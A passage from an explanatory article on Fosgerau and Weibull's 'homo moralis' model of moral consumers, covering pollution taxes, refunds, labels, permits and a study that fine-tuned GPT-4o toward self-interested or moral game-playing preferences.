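| 10 | €1.00 | €2.80 | €10.00 |
| 1,000 | €0.01 | €2.01 | €10.00 |

As the population grows, a selfish consumer's share of the damage shrinks almost to zero, but a moral consumer still counts at least a fraction κ of the total. As with the fishing hooks, this works only because she imagines many people following her rule, not just one.

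The buyer doesn't need to guess how much others will buy, because each unit adds the same pollution damage regardless. If damage instead grows faster as pollution accumulates, her best rule also depends on how much they buy.

### What this means for taxes

The standard remedy for pollution, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is to tax each unit by the damage it does. Moral consumers already limit their pollution voluntarily. Fosgerau and Weibull prove that whether this lowers the tax needed depends on whether these consumers know what happens to the revenue.

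Suppose the product costs 20 euros to make and the government returns all the tax revenue equally to the population. People should buy the product only if it is worth at least 30 euros to them, which is the cost of making it plus the damage. The table shows when they actually buy it, in a large population with κ = 0.2.

| Tax | Consumers who know about the refund buy if it is worth | Consumers who don't know buy if it is worth |
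|---|---|---|
| €0 | €22 or more | €22 or more |
| €8 | €28.40 or more | €30 or more |
| €10 | €30 or more | €32 or more |

A consumer who knows about the refund realizes that if others bought as she does, they would do more damage but also pay more tax into the common pot. With a tax of 10 euros, the extra damage and the extra revenue cancel, so she has no moral reason to hold back. She behaves like a selfish consumer, although her morality hasn't weakened. A consumer who doesn't know about the refund counts the damage in the price and part of it again in her conscience, so the best tax for her is (1 − κ) times the damage, or 8 euros.

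If some consumers know about the refund and others don't, the best tax is between 8 and 10 euros and isn't quite right for either group. This is probably the usual situation. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in Canada and Switzerland in which many residents didn't know they had received carbon tax refunds. The surveys don't show that people who learn of a refund respond as the theorem predicts.

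When consumers differ in κ and don't know about the refund, the best tax is still below the damage, but no single tax leads everyone to the right choice. If they do know, a tax equal to the damage produces the best material outcome however moral they are. When Fosgerau and Weibull also count consumers' moral satisfaction as part of welfare, they prove that this tax is uniquely optimal under extra conditions, including that nobody's κ is above about 0.83.

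Environmental labels also work differently when consumers are moral. They have no effect if the tax equals the damage and everyone knows about the refund, because the price already reflects the damage shown on the label. Without a tax, labels steer moral consumers away from the most harmful products but can increase the total number of products sold, because consumers also learn which products are fairly clean.

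Governments can instead cap total pollution and sell permits. If a consumer knows the cap is fixed, she realizes that more purchases by people like her would raise the price of permits but not the amount of pollution. Fosgerau and Weibull prove that if the cap is no higher than the pollution level a full tax would produce, there is an equilibrium in which all such consumers with κ below 1 act selfishly.

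In a well-known case, Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late, and more parents came late. Fosgerau and Weibull acknowledge that their model can't explain this, because a fine always makes the fined behavior less attractive to homo moralis. Parents may have felt less guilty once they were paying for the delay, a motive the formula leaves out.

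### Language models trained on the formula

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each version learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with worked solutions. The solutions maximized self-interest for one version and the homo moralis formula with κ = 0.5 for the other. The researchers then ran both versions on the eighteen games from Tilburg, 50 times each. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the moral version cooperated 89% of the time and the self-interested version never did, while the original model cooperated 98% of the time whether or not the payoffs favored it. The training was only partly successful, since the moral version's choices fit a κ of 0.41 but the self-interested version's fit 0.17 instead of zero. In a further test, pairs of agents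 set prices as competing firms, in three runs of 300 rounds for each set of instructions. In a single round, selfish firms would charge 1.47, and firms that maximized their joint profit would charge 1.93. When the instructions encouraged competition, the self-interested pairs charged prices scattered around 1.47, and the moral pairs often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may make agents more competitive, but the formula predicts the opposite. A firm that imagines its rival charging the same price has a reason to charge more, and by my calculation two firms with κ = 0.5 would each charge about 1.71 in a single round. The low prices are evidence that these models did not apply the rule they learned from the prisoner's dilemmas to the market.
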